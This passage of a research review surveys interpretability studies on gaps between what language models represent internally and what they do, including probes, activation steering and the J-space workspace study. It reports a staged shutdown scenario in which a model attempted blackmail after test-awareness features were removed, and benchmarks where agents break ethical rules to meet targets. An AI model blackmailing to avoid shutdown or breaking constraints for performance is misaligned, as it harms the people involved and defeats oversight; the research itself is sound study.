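Chen and colleagues report the results as AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random forbidden case above a random permitted one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best results were 0.875 for Qwen, 0.840 for Gemma and 0.756 for Mistral. These scores are slightly inflated because the best layer of each model was picked afterwards. Even so, the models still carry a good deal of information about what is forbidden when they choose, though Mistral, with its lower score, may have lost some of it.

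A separate, easier check on Qwen suggests how a model could have this information and still misuse it. The transferred probe ranked the cases perfectly, but with its original cut-off it classified them no better than chance. Moving the cut-off raised its accuracy to 97%. A later part of the model that had learned to use the activity in one kind of prompt might similarly apply the wrong cut-off in the other, although nobody has shown that this happens.

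### Pushing on one and watching the other

The probes show only that the information is available. To find out what controls the outputs, Chen and colleagues computed the direction in which a small change to the model's activity would most shift the judgement towards BLOCK. They averaged this direction over the training scenarios to get a *judgement direction*. They did the same with the action margin to get an *action direction*, which pushes the model away from the forbidden call. Then they added each direction, at equal strength, to the activity at the end of the prompt.

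| Model | Effect of the judgement direction on judgement | Effect of the judgement direction on action | Effect of the action direction on action | Judgement direction's effect on action as a share of the action direction's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.88 | 0.0020 | 0.095 | 2.1% |
| Gemma | 42.7 | −0.0017 | 0.046 | 3.6% |
| Mistral | 6.5 | 0.0007 | 0.064 | 1.0% |

Positive numbers are shifts towards safety. The percentages ignore the sign, so Gemma's 3.6% is a very small push in the wrong direction.

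The action direction comes from the action margin itself, so almost any other direction would look weak beside it. A random direction provides a baseline for the percentages. Qwen's activity at each layer is a list of 5,120 numbers, so a random direction would typically have about 1/√5120, or 1.4%, of the best direction's effect, if effects grow in proportion to the size of the change. By this rough standard, the judgement direction has about as much effect on the action as a random direction would.

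The action direction also has modest effects. A shift of 0.095 lowers the forbidden call's score relative to the alternatives by about 9%. That would reverse a close choice like the one in the example above, but not a strong preference.

A single average direction could miss other ways of controlling an output, so Chen and colleagues also compared the 16 main directions for judgement with the 16 main directions for action. Two random sets would overlap by 16/5120, or 0.31%. At a middle layer of Qwen, the overlap was 2.50%, eight times chance but still small.

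Noise in the estimates doesn't seem to explain the small overlap between judgement and action directions. In Qwen, judgement directions estimated from separate halves of the training scenarios overlapped by 53%, and action directions by 55%. Judgement directions from one half and action directions from the other overlapped by only 1.9%.

Relatively high overlap can also be misleading. Overlap was highest, at 7.13%, in a late layer of Gemma where the action direction had almost no effect on the action.

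The reverse test gave less consistent results. In Gemma, the action direction pushed the judgement strongly towards ALLOW in all 60 cases, even though it pushes the model's choice away from the forbidden call. In Mistral, the effect on judgement changed sign from layer to layer, and in Qwen it was small. Chen and colleagues therefore don't claim a double dissociation, because they found an edit that changes the judgement and barely changes the action, but none that reliably changes the action and barely changes the judgement.

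### Why a written verdict works better

In these tests the model judged and acted in separate runs. Chen and colleagues also put both steps into one continuous text, where one line gives the verdict BLOCK and a later line asks for the final action. They applied the judgement direction just before the verdict but kept the written verdict the same. The model's internal leaning towards BLOCK rose sharply, but its later preference among the calls changed no more than when they applied a random direction. The action direction, applied later in the same text, still shifted that preference.

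They got a similar result without using a computed direction. They paired each scenario with a twin that was identical except that its policy permitted the call. They then took the model's activity just before the verdict in one twin and inserted it into the other. As long as the written verdict stayed the same, the later preference hardly changed. In Mistral, 10 of the 120 swaps changed the verdict, and when the new verdict went into the text, the action margin shifted by 0.135 on average.

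Writing BLOCK instead of ALLOW into the action prompt had effects of similar size: 0.152 in Mistral, 0.132 in Qwen and 0.099 in Gemma. All three are larger than the action direction's effects in the table. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treats a written verdict as new input, and that the activity that produced the verdict doesn't affect the choice in the same way.

"Weak control" here therefore describes only the verdict's hidden influence on the action, which doesn't pass through the text. When an agent writes its verdict down before acting, the written verdict strongly influences the action, but the experiment deliberately excluded that effect by holding the text fixed. The hidden influence matters most when an agent acts without first writing down whether the action is allowed.

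The results also don't show that the models have two representations of what is forbidden. As with the delivery robot's two readers, the edits may affect only the steps that turn a single representation of the policy into a word or a tool call. That representation could be where the policy appears in the prompt, so edits near the verdict or at the end of the prompt would not change it. A more decisive experiment would edit the activity where the policy appears and test whether the judgement and the action change together.

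### Measuring the gap between belief and action

Okcu and colleagues estimated what an agent believes and wants, then calculated what it should do. Their agent was gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, moving through the grid with a key and a locked door. At each step it saw the whole grid as text and whether it held the key, but not its earlier moves. It wrote out some reasoning, then chose LEFT, RIGHT, UP or DOWN. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs.

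Three probes read the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Combining their outputs gives an estimate of the agent's belief, as a probability q(s) for each of the 142 possible states s.

To estimate the agent's preferences, they used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which finds the values that would best explain an agent's choices. They fitted a function g that assigns a value to each state, with moves to higher-valued states modelled as more probable.

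If T(s, a) is the state that move a leads to from state s, and the agent actually chose a, the belief-action gap is

R = max over a′ of E_q[ g(T(s, a′)) ] − E_q[ g(T(s, a)) ]

E_q is the average over states, weighted by the agent's estimated belief. R is the value the agent gave up by not choosing the move that was best given its own beliefs and preferences.

Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the agent is in cell X and a 20% chance that it is in cell Y. Going up leads to a state worth 5 from X and 0 from Y. Going right leads to a state worth 1 from X and 6 from Y.

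- Up is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.
- Right is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.

If the agent goes right, R = 4 − 2 = 2. If it goes up, R = 0, even if it is in Y and would have done better to go right. A mistaken belief doesn't increase R by itself, so R is useful for separating bad information from bad use of information.

Okcu and colleagues compared the move the model made after reasoning with the move it made when they forced an immediate answer. Moves made after reasoning agreed better with the model's estimated beliefs and preferences, with average R falling from 0.467 to 0.268. But the agent's position became harder to read after reasoning. The probes found its exact position in 13.1% of unfamiliar states, down from 34.8%, and the entropy of the estimated belief, a measure of how widely it spreads over the possible states, rose from 1.494 to 2.085.

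This counts against the simplest version of information loss, in which an agent acts badly because it has lost track of the facts. But R is only as reliable as the estimates used to compute it. Without reasoning, the value function predicted 29.2% of the agent's moves in unfamiliar states, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four moves. With reasoning, it predicted 45.2%. Okcu and colleagues fitted the function separately for each condition, so R may have fallen with reasoning partly because that condition's function fits better.

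A control experiment supports the view that the model's activity contains more information than can be seen in its behaviour. In a different grid with four rooms, the same method predicted 45.4% of the agent's own moves from the model's activity, but 96.0% of an optimal planner's moves when trained to predict those instead. Part of the difference must come from the agent's randomness, since a planner is easier to predict than a model that samples its moves, but the activity clearly contained information about the best move.

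### When the move settles

Okcu and colleagues tested when the model settled on a move by interrupting its reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and forcing a choice each time. They call the point after which the forced choice never changes the commitment point. The median commitment point came 49% of the way through the reasoning. The choice changed an average of six times before commitment. In the 753 decisions where the reasoning text also settled clearly on a move, the forced choice almost always settled earlier, typically by 523 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one).

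At many of these points, the model also answered questions about its surroundings, such as whether there was a wall to its left. Its accuracy went from 82.8% to 83.0% around the commitment point. The model's preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with any of its six answers about the current state becoming right or wrong. All six answers stayed correct in 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a worse one.

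Still, adding the answers to a statistical model that already used the agent's confidence and progress improved its predictions of when a good choice was about to turn into a bad one. As with the three wall collisions, though, these answers came from separate runs.

If the model often decides halfway through its reasoning, the rest could be an explanation after the fact, like the reasons people gave for choosing a face they had rejected. But the text still strongly influenced its choice of move. The researchers added one sentence in which the model appeared to double-check the grid and conclude that its second choice was correct. The model switched to that choice every time when its probability for the move it made without the added sentence was below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

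They also gave the model the start of its reasoning from a different decision. The model then assigned a probability of about 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that fit this borrowed reasoning and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that suited the actual grid, even though the correct grid was in its input the whole time. This suggests that the agent doesn't keep checking its plans against the world.

Edits to the model's activity worked much less well. The push did no better than a random one. Okcu and colleagues also tried replacing a small part of the activity with activity from another decision, but this never produced the intended move. Replacing all of the activity over the last 12 tokens of reasoning produced it in 20.8% of cases.

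The comparison between inserting text and editing the model's activity isn't quite fair. The inserted sentence names the move, while the researchers had to guess where in the activity to intervene and had no edit they knew would work in this model.

### Better information inside than in the answer

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 7B decide whether patients needed urgent help in 400 short medical cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model's answers flagged 65 of the hazards (45.1%). A probe on its internal activity separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues subtract the first percentage from the second and describe the result as a 53-percentage-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

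That subtraction mixes two measures. AUROC describes how well the probe ranks all the cases, while 45.1% is the share of hazards the model caught. Accuracy is a fairer comparison. The probe classified about 96% of the cases correctly and the model about 70%. The scoring program also searched for set phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice worded in other ways. With a better program, the detection rate rose to 72.9%.

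The probe may also be weaker evidence of the model's knowledge than its AUROC suggests. Its AUROC was already 96% at the earliest layer, before the model had done much processing, so the probe may rely heavily on the wording of the cases. A doctor had invented half of the cases, and 66% of those contained hazards, compared with only 6% of the other half, which came from real patient messages. A probe that could tell only whether a case was invented would reach an AUROC of about 83%.

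Basu and colleagues then tried to turn the internal information into better answers:

- In a second model, Steerling-8B, which routes its processing through thousands of named medical concepts, they changed the concepts linked to hazards. This corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but spoiled 25 of 47 correct detections. Changing random concepts did about as well.
- In Qwen, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks activity into many separate features. It found 3,695 features associated with hazards. Setting the top 20 to the levels seen in correct detections changed nothing. The random control also changed nothing, so this edit may simply have been too weak.
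- They also pushed Qwen's activity from the pattern typical of missed hazards towards the pattern typical of detected ones. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and spoiled 4 of 65 correct detections.

The last result shows that the activity can influence the answer, but it leaves three quarters of the errors in place.

### Knowing when to use a calculator

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, asked whether models call a tool when they need one. They counted a model as needing a tool for a question if it answered incorrectly at least once in ten attempts without one. Four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters then worked on 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator available and 817 factual questions with a search engine available.

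The models' decisions about whether to use a tool didn't match whether they needed one in 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. On arithmetic, most of Qwen3-8B's mismatches came from using the calculator when it didn't need to, while most of Llama-3.2-3B's came from not using it when it should have.

Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. Both worked fairly well on arithmetic, but the need probe was less accurate on factual questions. Just before the model started its answer, the two probes relied on nearly perpendicular directions in the last layers. The same was true of a much larger model with 70 billion parameters. Most errors occurred on questions where the need probe was right but the model acted otherwise, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that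 the main problem is turning knowledge into action.

The study's method is biased toward this conclusion. The need probe was trained to match the true labels, so it was bound to be right fairly often, but nothing trained the model's actions to match the probe's output. The perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than they seem, because two probes for weakly related labels will usually point in different directions.

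Their interventions are more persuasive. Pushing the activity along the action probe's direction corrected between 66% and 100% of the wrong choices, depending on the model and task, so editing activity along the right direction can control an action. A second intervention used the need probe to overrule the model on questions outside the probe's training set, forcing a tool call when the probe indicated a need and preventing one when it didn't. On arithmetic, mismatches fell from 41.6% to 9.4% in Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. On factual questions, they fell by roughly a third to a half.

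Asking the models directly worked less well. When Cheng and colleagues had them say whether a tool was necessary before acting, the answers were a poor guide to whether it was. Llama-3.1-8B said no tool was necessary for any of the 817 factual questions, and then never searched. On arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B's calculator use matched its stated answer about 98% of the time, but asking changed whether it used the calculator on 49% of the problems. As with the written BLOCK, putting a judgement into the text made the models act on it, this time even though the judgement was often wrong. A probe can therefore find better information than the model's stated answer provides, and a researcher who asks first may change the behaviour under study.

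### Is the information missing or just weak?

Complete information loss doesn't fit these results. The best evidence against it is the experiment in which a probe's output overrode the model's choices. The probe couldn't have corrected so many choices on new questions if the model's activity contained no information about need. Partial loss is still possible, especially in Mistral and on factual questions, where the probes did worse.

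"Weak control" is the better description, but it covers at least two situations. Information about a policy might have little effect on the choice, or it might have a large effect that the user's request outweighs. Suppose the model's preference for a forbidden call is b − w × f, where b is how strongly the request favors the call, f is how strongly the model represents the call as forbidden, and w is how much that representation affects the choice. With b = 2, w = 1 and f = 1, the result is 1, so the model still prefers the forbidden call. Doubling f would reduce the result to 0. If w were 0.02, doubling f would reduce it by only 0.02.

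The tiny effect of Chen and colleagues' judgement direction suggests a small w only if pushing the model's activity in that direction increases f. It may instead increase only the model's tendency to write BLOCK.

*Represented but Not Used* (2026) gives some reason to think that a model's internal representation of value has some, though weak, control over its choices. It reports that an action's value can be read from the model's activity even when the model picks a worse action, and that pushing the activity along some of the directions linked to value shifts the model's preferences. If so, the information and the choice are connected, perhaps strongly enough for engineers to use.

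### What is known about frontier models

All of this evidence comes from open models that are far less capable than the best commercial ones. Outside researchers can't edit the internal activity of most commercial models, and the comparable public tests of these models measure only what they do and say.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, which first appeared in 2025 and now covers newer models, comes closest to testing this. The benchmark puts agents under pressure to meet performance targets that they can reach by breaking ethical rules. It then has each model judge its own misbehaviour in a separate query. Grok-4.20 misbehaved in 49 runs and judged 46 of them unethical. GPT-5.5 judged 82.4% of its bad runs unethical. Claude Opus 4.7 had no bad runs to judge.

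These models can evidently recognise such violations afterwards, but they may not have done so during the task. Judging a finished run is easier than noticing a problem partway through, and a model acting as judge has no target to meet. Behaviour alone can't show whether the models failed to recognise the violations during the task or recognised them without changing what they did.

*AURA-Eval* (2026) tested whether 20 models act safely in risky situations. When there was a safe way to do the task, frontier models acted unsafely in 5.4% to 7.4% of cases. When there was none, and the model had to refuse or intervene, they acted unsafely in 26.8% to 40.0% of cases. All 20 models did worse when there was no safe way to do the task. This is roughly what we would expect if models often detect the danger but carry out the request anyway, though it would also happen if the danger were harder to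 detect in those cases.

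## Which of its internal states can a language model put into words?

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of which internal states a model can report and what else the model uses those states for. Because Anthropic builds the Claude models, the team could run experiments on the models' internal activity that outsiders can't. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated their main tests on two related models, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

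The researchers looked for activity that makes a model more likely to say a particular word later, even if not immediately. Then they changed that activity to see on which tasks the model's behavior changed.

### From internal activity to a list of words

Let h be the list of numbers that the model computes for one token at one layer. A small change to h causes a roughly proportional change in the final layer's list at that token and every later one, so a table called a *Jacobian* can describe the effect. Each entry is how much one number in the final list changes per unit change in one number of h.

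This table differs from text to text, because a pattern that makes the model say "Spanish" in one context may do something else in another. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged the tables over many token positions and 1,000 short texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Every model of this type also has a fixed matrix W that turns the final list into a score for each token in its vocabulary. Applying the average table and then this matrix gives the *Jacobian lens*:

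lens(h) = softmax( W · norm( J · h ) )

"Norm" rescales the list, and "softmax" turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The highest-scoring words are the ones that, on average, h would make the model more likely to say now or later.

Suppose h has only two numbers and the researchers average over two texts. Raising the first number by 1 raises the score of "Spanish" by 1 in one text and by 3 in the other, so the average is 2. Raising the second number by 1 raises the score by 3 in one text and lowers it by 3 in the other, so the average is 0. The lens vector for "Spanish" is then (2, 0). If h is (1.5, 4), its score for "Spanish" is 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 4 = 3, before rescaling. The second number strongly affects the score in both texts, but the lens gives it no weight because the two effects cancel. Averaging separates a general tendency to say a word from effects specific to one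 context, though it could also miss something that a model can report only in unusual contexts.

An older method, the logit lens, applies W to h without J. It agrees closely with the Jacobian lens in the last layers. In earlier layers, the Jacobian lens often produces relevant words where the logit lens produces fragments.

The vocabulary contains more tokens than h contains numbers, so some combination of the lens vectors could reproduce almost any pattern of activity. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the set of patterns that a model can build by adding together only a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25, each with a positive weight. They can then split any real pattern into the closest J-space pattern and a remainder.

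The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activity at any layer. The same artificial neurons carry both the J-space and the rest of the activity.

### Early, middle and late layers

The words the lens produces depend on which layer it is applied to. In roughly the first third of the layers, the words are mostly noise. From about 38% to 92% of the way through the network, they name things the model is working on, and the same words often persist over several tokens. In the last few layers, they switch to the token the model is about to produce. Gurnee and colleagues call the middle range the workspace and the last few layers the motor range.

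In one test, researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. When the model was partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" in the middle layers, and words such as "imagery" and "thinking". In the final layers it showed "edly", the rest of the word.

The noise in the early layers could be a fault of the lens, since those layers are furthest from the output it is meant to predict. To check, the researchers gave the model sentences containing an artificial blend of two countries' names and measured its activity without the lens. As they changed the blend, activity in the early layers moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about 38% of the way through the network, it jumped sharply between the two. So the network changes at about this depth, although the early layers might still contain reportable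 information in a form the lens can't decode.

### What controls an answer

When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". They replaced the "Soccer" pattern with an equally strong "Rugby" pattern, and the model answered "Rugby".

This result is close to guaranteed, because the method was designed to find patterns that affect what the model says. A more informative experiment compared the J-space with the rest of the model's representation of a concept. The researchers recorded the model's activity when someone asked about the concept, subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and split the result into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance.

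They then tried to change the model's answer by editing each part by the same amount. Swapping the J-space part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in only 5%, and in none when the researchers also held the relevant J-space activity fixed. A probe might well find the concept in the remainder, but that activity has almost no effect on the report.

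### Naming a language and writing in it

The experiments most directly relevant to report and action compare several tasks that depend on the same fact. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage, without naming the language, and asked it to do different things with the passage. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. For example, if the activity contains 5 units of the "Spanish" pattern and 1 of the "French" pattern, the swap leaves 1 of "Spanish" and 5 of "French" and changes nothing else.

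| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway | Yes | Yes |

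The passage in the last task contained an inserted French sentence. Across eight passages, the swap changed the language the model named and the inferences it made on nearly every trial, but barely affected how it continued the text or whether it detected a switch.

"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all of these tasks. So the information was present in the J-space even when the model was continuing the passage, but it didn't control the continuation. The swap also changed the model's inferences, moving it from García Márquez to Hugo, so its effect wasn't limited to the word for the language.

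One weakness of the experiment is that the researchers made the swap only while the model processed the question, not the passage. A model that continues a Spanish text can still pick up the language from the Spanish words in front of it. That fits the claim that writing doesn't depend on the J-space, but it makes the test easier to pass than if the researchers had made the swap throughout the text.

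### Counting characters

In a second experiment, the researchers made the swap at every position, using short passages whose lines all break at about the same width. To continue such a passage properly, a model has to track how many characters are in the current line, because that determines where the next break should go. The researchers asked the model to continue the passage, to say how many characters a line contained, or to give only the first letter of that number.

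In one example, the model answered "46" to the direct question and "F", for "forty-six", to the question about the first letter. In the J-space, the researchers then replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties. The answers became "65" and "S", but the line break did not move. They found the same pattern across 11 passages.

Unlike "Spanish", the count was almost entirely absent from the J-space when the model was only continuing the text. It appeared there when somebody asked for it, and at even more positions when the model needed it to work out a first letter. The swap therefore had almost nothing to change during the continuation, so it isn't surprising that the line break didn't move. The useful finding is that the model could place its line breaks correctly without the count in the J-space.

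This looks like the overlapping arrangement described for the delivery robot. The model presumably tracks the line's length in one form, uses it directly to place the break, and converts it into a number word when a question requires one. The swap provides half of a double dissociation, and the other half would be an edit that moves the line break without changing the stated count.

### Which tasks need the J-space?

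The same approach works for reasoning that the model doesn't write out. When Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider", a word that was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, these swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

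Other swaps were less reliable. Replacing one country, month, animal or number with another worked in 76 of 192 trials across 16 kinds of question, and doubling the strength of the edit raised that to 101. Most failures involved words that were only weakly present in the J-space before the swap. Number words did worst, either because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the lens doesn't capture its representation of them.

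To test the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at every token over a range of layers. They spared the words the model was already likely to say next, so that they wouldn't simply be deleting its answer. Under the heaviest version, which covered the most layers, they found:

| Almost no effect | Well below the smaller, unedited Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Trivia questions |
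| Finding an answer in a passage | Questions that need several steps |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Summarising |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable English | Translating |
| Picking the odd one out | Completing analogies, decoding a cipher, writing sonnets |

Accuracy on questions that needed several steps fell almost to zero. On school mathematics problems, it fell much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. Presumably, the written steps took over part of the J-space's role. Similarly, in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, a written verdict influenced tool choices more than a hidden one.

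The researchers describe the tasks the model still did well as automatic and those it did worse as flexible. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space, but answers to trivia questions got much worse. Answers to multiple-choice questions may not have got worse because the right answer is among the options. Translation also got worse, even though language models have had a great deal of practice at it.

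Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict in advance whether a task will need the J-space. They suggest defining "automatic" tasks, for language models, as those that don't depend on it. Automatic tasks would then be independent of the J-space by definition, and the experiments would show which tasks are automatic instead of confirming a theory about them.

### Is it a global workspace?

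The study takes its name from *global workspace theory*, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised systems that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. Information becomes conscious, in the sense that a person can report it and reason with it, when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version in which nerve cells with long connections form the workspace.

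Anthropic invited Dehaene and Naccache to comment. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the discovery of the J-space a landmark and accept several parallels between it and the human workspace. Both contain reportable information, have limited capacity, and make one piece of information available for many purposes. Deliberate reasoning depends on them, while routine processing goes on outside them.

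They also list important differences:

- In people, information enters the workspace through *ignition*, a sudden jump in activity that sustains itself and spreads widely. The first draft of the study didn't show anything similar. The later experiment with blended country names found an abrupt change, but Dehaene and Naccache still say that ignition remains to be fully demonstrated.
- People can hold perhaps three or four items in mind, while about 25 lens vectors are active at once. Many of these stand for the same idea, however. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at a time, and only one or two in any single layer.
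- The brain's workspace should consist partly of dedicated cells. The J-space has no neurons of its own.
- Loops of activity sustain the contents of the human workspace. A transformer passes information through its layers in one direction. It can extend its processing only by writing tokens and reading them back.
- Claude has no body and no lasting memory of past conversations, so any sense of self it had would probably be very different from a person's.

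In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Butlin, Shiller and colleagues are more cautious about the word "workspace". They find strong evidence that some representations are available for both report and reasoning, but less evidence that a common mechanism connects them. The lens selects patterns for their effect on later words, so it should tend to find influential patterns even if each works through a different mechanism.

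Findings about languages and countries are a reasonable guide to other subjects if a shared mechanism serves everything in the J-space. If the J-space is instead a loose collection, a model might report and reason about countries from the same representation but not do so for permissions or dangers.

### Describing a sum it did another way

Dehaene and Naccache also discuss what the J-space may leave out. They cite a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which found that when a model explained how it had added two numbers, it described the method children learn at school, although it had computed the sum another way.

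They compare this with choice blindness and with visual illusions that affect what people see more than how they move. The illusions are a weak comparison because researchers dispute how to measure that difference. Choice blindness is closer, but those experiments involve secretly swapping what a person chose, and nobody secretly changed the model's sum. The split-brain patient who explained his choice of a shovel is a better match.

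Dehaene and Naccache say the evidence for such a split in the J-space is still thin. Arithmetic experiments by Gurnee and colleagues suggest how the split might arise. The researchers gave Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and the lens showed 21, 42 and 49, in the order the calculation requires. These are results, though, and the method that turns 4 and 17 into 21 could lie entirely outside the J-space. The model might then be able to list its intermediate results accurately but only give the textbook method when asked how it got each one.

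### An imperfect lens and its replication

The lens has one vector for each token, so it can name only concepts that have a single-token name. "Prompt injection", a kind of attack hidden in the text a model reads, shows up as two separate words. The lens also doesn't show how the model connects the words in a list such as "spider, legs, eight". Gurnee and colleagues report that some lists make no sense to them. For these reasons, the model may be able to report a concept that doesn't appear in the lens.

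Anthropic was also studying its own products, and people outside the company can't repeat the edits on Claude. But it released its code, and Neel Nanda says in his invited commentary that he replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Nanda leads a Google DeepMind team studying the internals of language models. He is persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, but is less sure of the finer details, which may not hold in other models. He considers the J-space a useful approximation of this memory that will miss some concepts and produce false alarms.

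This replication is stronger evidence than the other commentaries because it tests the method on a model from a different developer. Dehaene and Naccache helped shape the theory that the study seems to support, and they discussed the work with Anthropic's researchers while it was still changing. They also disclose that Claude Opus 4.8 helped with the first draft of their commentary.

### From continuing a text to choosing an action

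In the two experiments that most clearly separate reporting an internal state from using it in other ways, the other use is writing more text. A line break is an action in the sense that the model outputs it, but the model doesn't have to compare possible breaks to reach a goal, and the break changes nothing in the world. Models also spend most of their training continuing text. An agent deciding whether to delete a file faces a less familiar problem and may solve it differently.

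One example in the study is closer to a decision. The researchers gave the model a record of its past choices between A and B, ending with A, and told it that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. They asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch, then answer with one letter. The lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. When they swapped the patterns for these words, both choices flipped.

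Here the J-space controlled the choice, which seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that pushing a model towards BLOCK barely changed which tool it preferred. But "switch" is a plan and BLOCK is a judgement about a plan, and a model could well act on a plan in its J-space while giving little weight to a judgement there. The prompt also named both strategies and included an instruction to consider them, so it called for the kind of deliberate reasoning that depends on the J-space.

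Gurnee and colleagues also used a staged scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 handles a company's email and discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Without intervention, the model's reasoning identified the scenario as a test in 71% of runs, and the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the reasoning mentioned a test in only 3% of runs, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

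The edit affected the agent's action, but it may have done so indirectly. The model wrote out its reasoning before acting, and the edit changed what it wrote. Written text strongly influences what models do next, so the blackmail could have followed from the altered reasoning rather than directly from the J-space.

In another experiment, the J-space registered an objection that the model usually didn't act on. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between two outcomes and started its answer with the one it had earlier rejected. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the J-space, yet the model went on to argue for that outcome in 88% of cases. When they started its answer with a factual error or an obviously wrong claim about someone else's preference, it defended the error only 3% of the time.

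A more direct test would give an agent a fact that matters to both a question and an action, such as whether a door is locked, and swap that fact in the J-space, with no written reasoning before the agent answers or acts. The result might depend on how well the agent has practised the action. Gurnee and colleagues warn that harmful behaviour could bypass the J-space once training has reinforced it enough to make it automatic. An agent's reports might then reveal its reasons for unfamiliar actions but not for habitual ones.

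## How can training mix or distort the two?

Besides making some actions automatic, training can make an agent's world model less accurate or leave the agent's movements nearly independent of facts it represents. Training can also teach the agent to give answers people approve of instead of answers that fit its own information.

### When reward changes the estimate

Suppose the delivery robot's world model contains a single number, p, the robot's estimate of the chance that the door to room 12 is open. The door is actually open 30% of the time, and an open door is worth 10 points to the robot.

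If engineers train the estimate only to predict well, they might use *log loss*. This is −log p when the door turns out to be open and −log(1 − p) when it turns out to be shut. The average over many visits is

L(p) = −0.3 log p − 0.7 log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.30, the true frequency.

Now suppose the engineers train the whole robot on one combined score, the prediction loss minus 0.05 times the reward that the model expects:

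L(p) − 0.05 × 10p

Training lowers this score by following its slope, which is −0.3/p + 0.7/(1 − p) − 0.5. At p = 0.30 the first two terms cancel and leave −0.5, so raising the estimate lowers the score. As p rises further, the prediction loss increases more steeply. The slope reaches zero, and the estimate stops rising, when p² + p − 0.6 = 0, at p ≈ 0.42.

The door is still open 30% of the time, so the robot earns no more than before, although its model now predicts 4.2 points per visit instead of 3. The size of the error depends on the weight and the loss function. With a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.05, the estimate rises to 0.87. With the weight kept at 0.05 but squared error instead of log loss, it rises to 0.55.

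If the robot uses this estimate both to answer questions and to plan, both its reports and its actions will be affected by the error. Suppose a trip to the door reduces the robot's score by 4 points. The trip is really worth 3 − 4 = −1, but the robot values it at 4.2 − 4 = 0.2 and goes. When asked, it also reports a 42% chance of finding the door open. A researcher who checked only whether its reports matched its behaviour would find nothing wrong.

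This effect can arise whenever a network computes expected reward from its world model and training adjusts every parameter that contributed to the result, even if engineers didn't deliberately write such a sum.

### Blocking the gradient

The slopes of a score with respect to all of a network's parameters make up its *gradient*. A *stop-gradient*, written sg, passes a number forward unchanged but treats it as a constant when the computer works out the slopes. Let a be the probability that the robot makes the trip. With a stop-gradient on the estimate, the combined score becomes

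L(p) − 0.05 × a × (10 × sg(p) − 4)

The reward term now has no slope with respect to p, so training the policy leaves the estimate at 0.30. The term still has a slope with respect to a. Since 10 × 0.30 − 4 is negative, training lowers a, and the robot learns to stay away. Without the block, if the robot started out making nearly every trip, training could raise the estimate to 0.42, which would make the trips look worthwhile.

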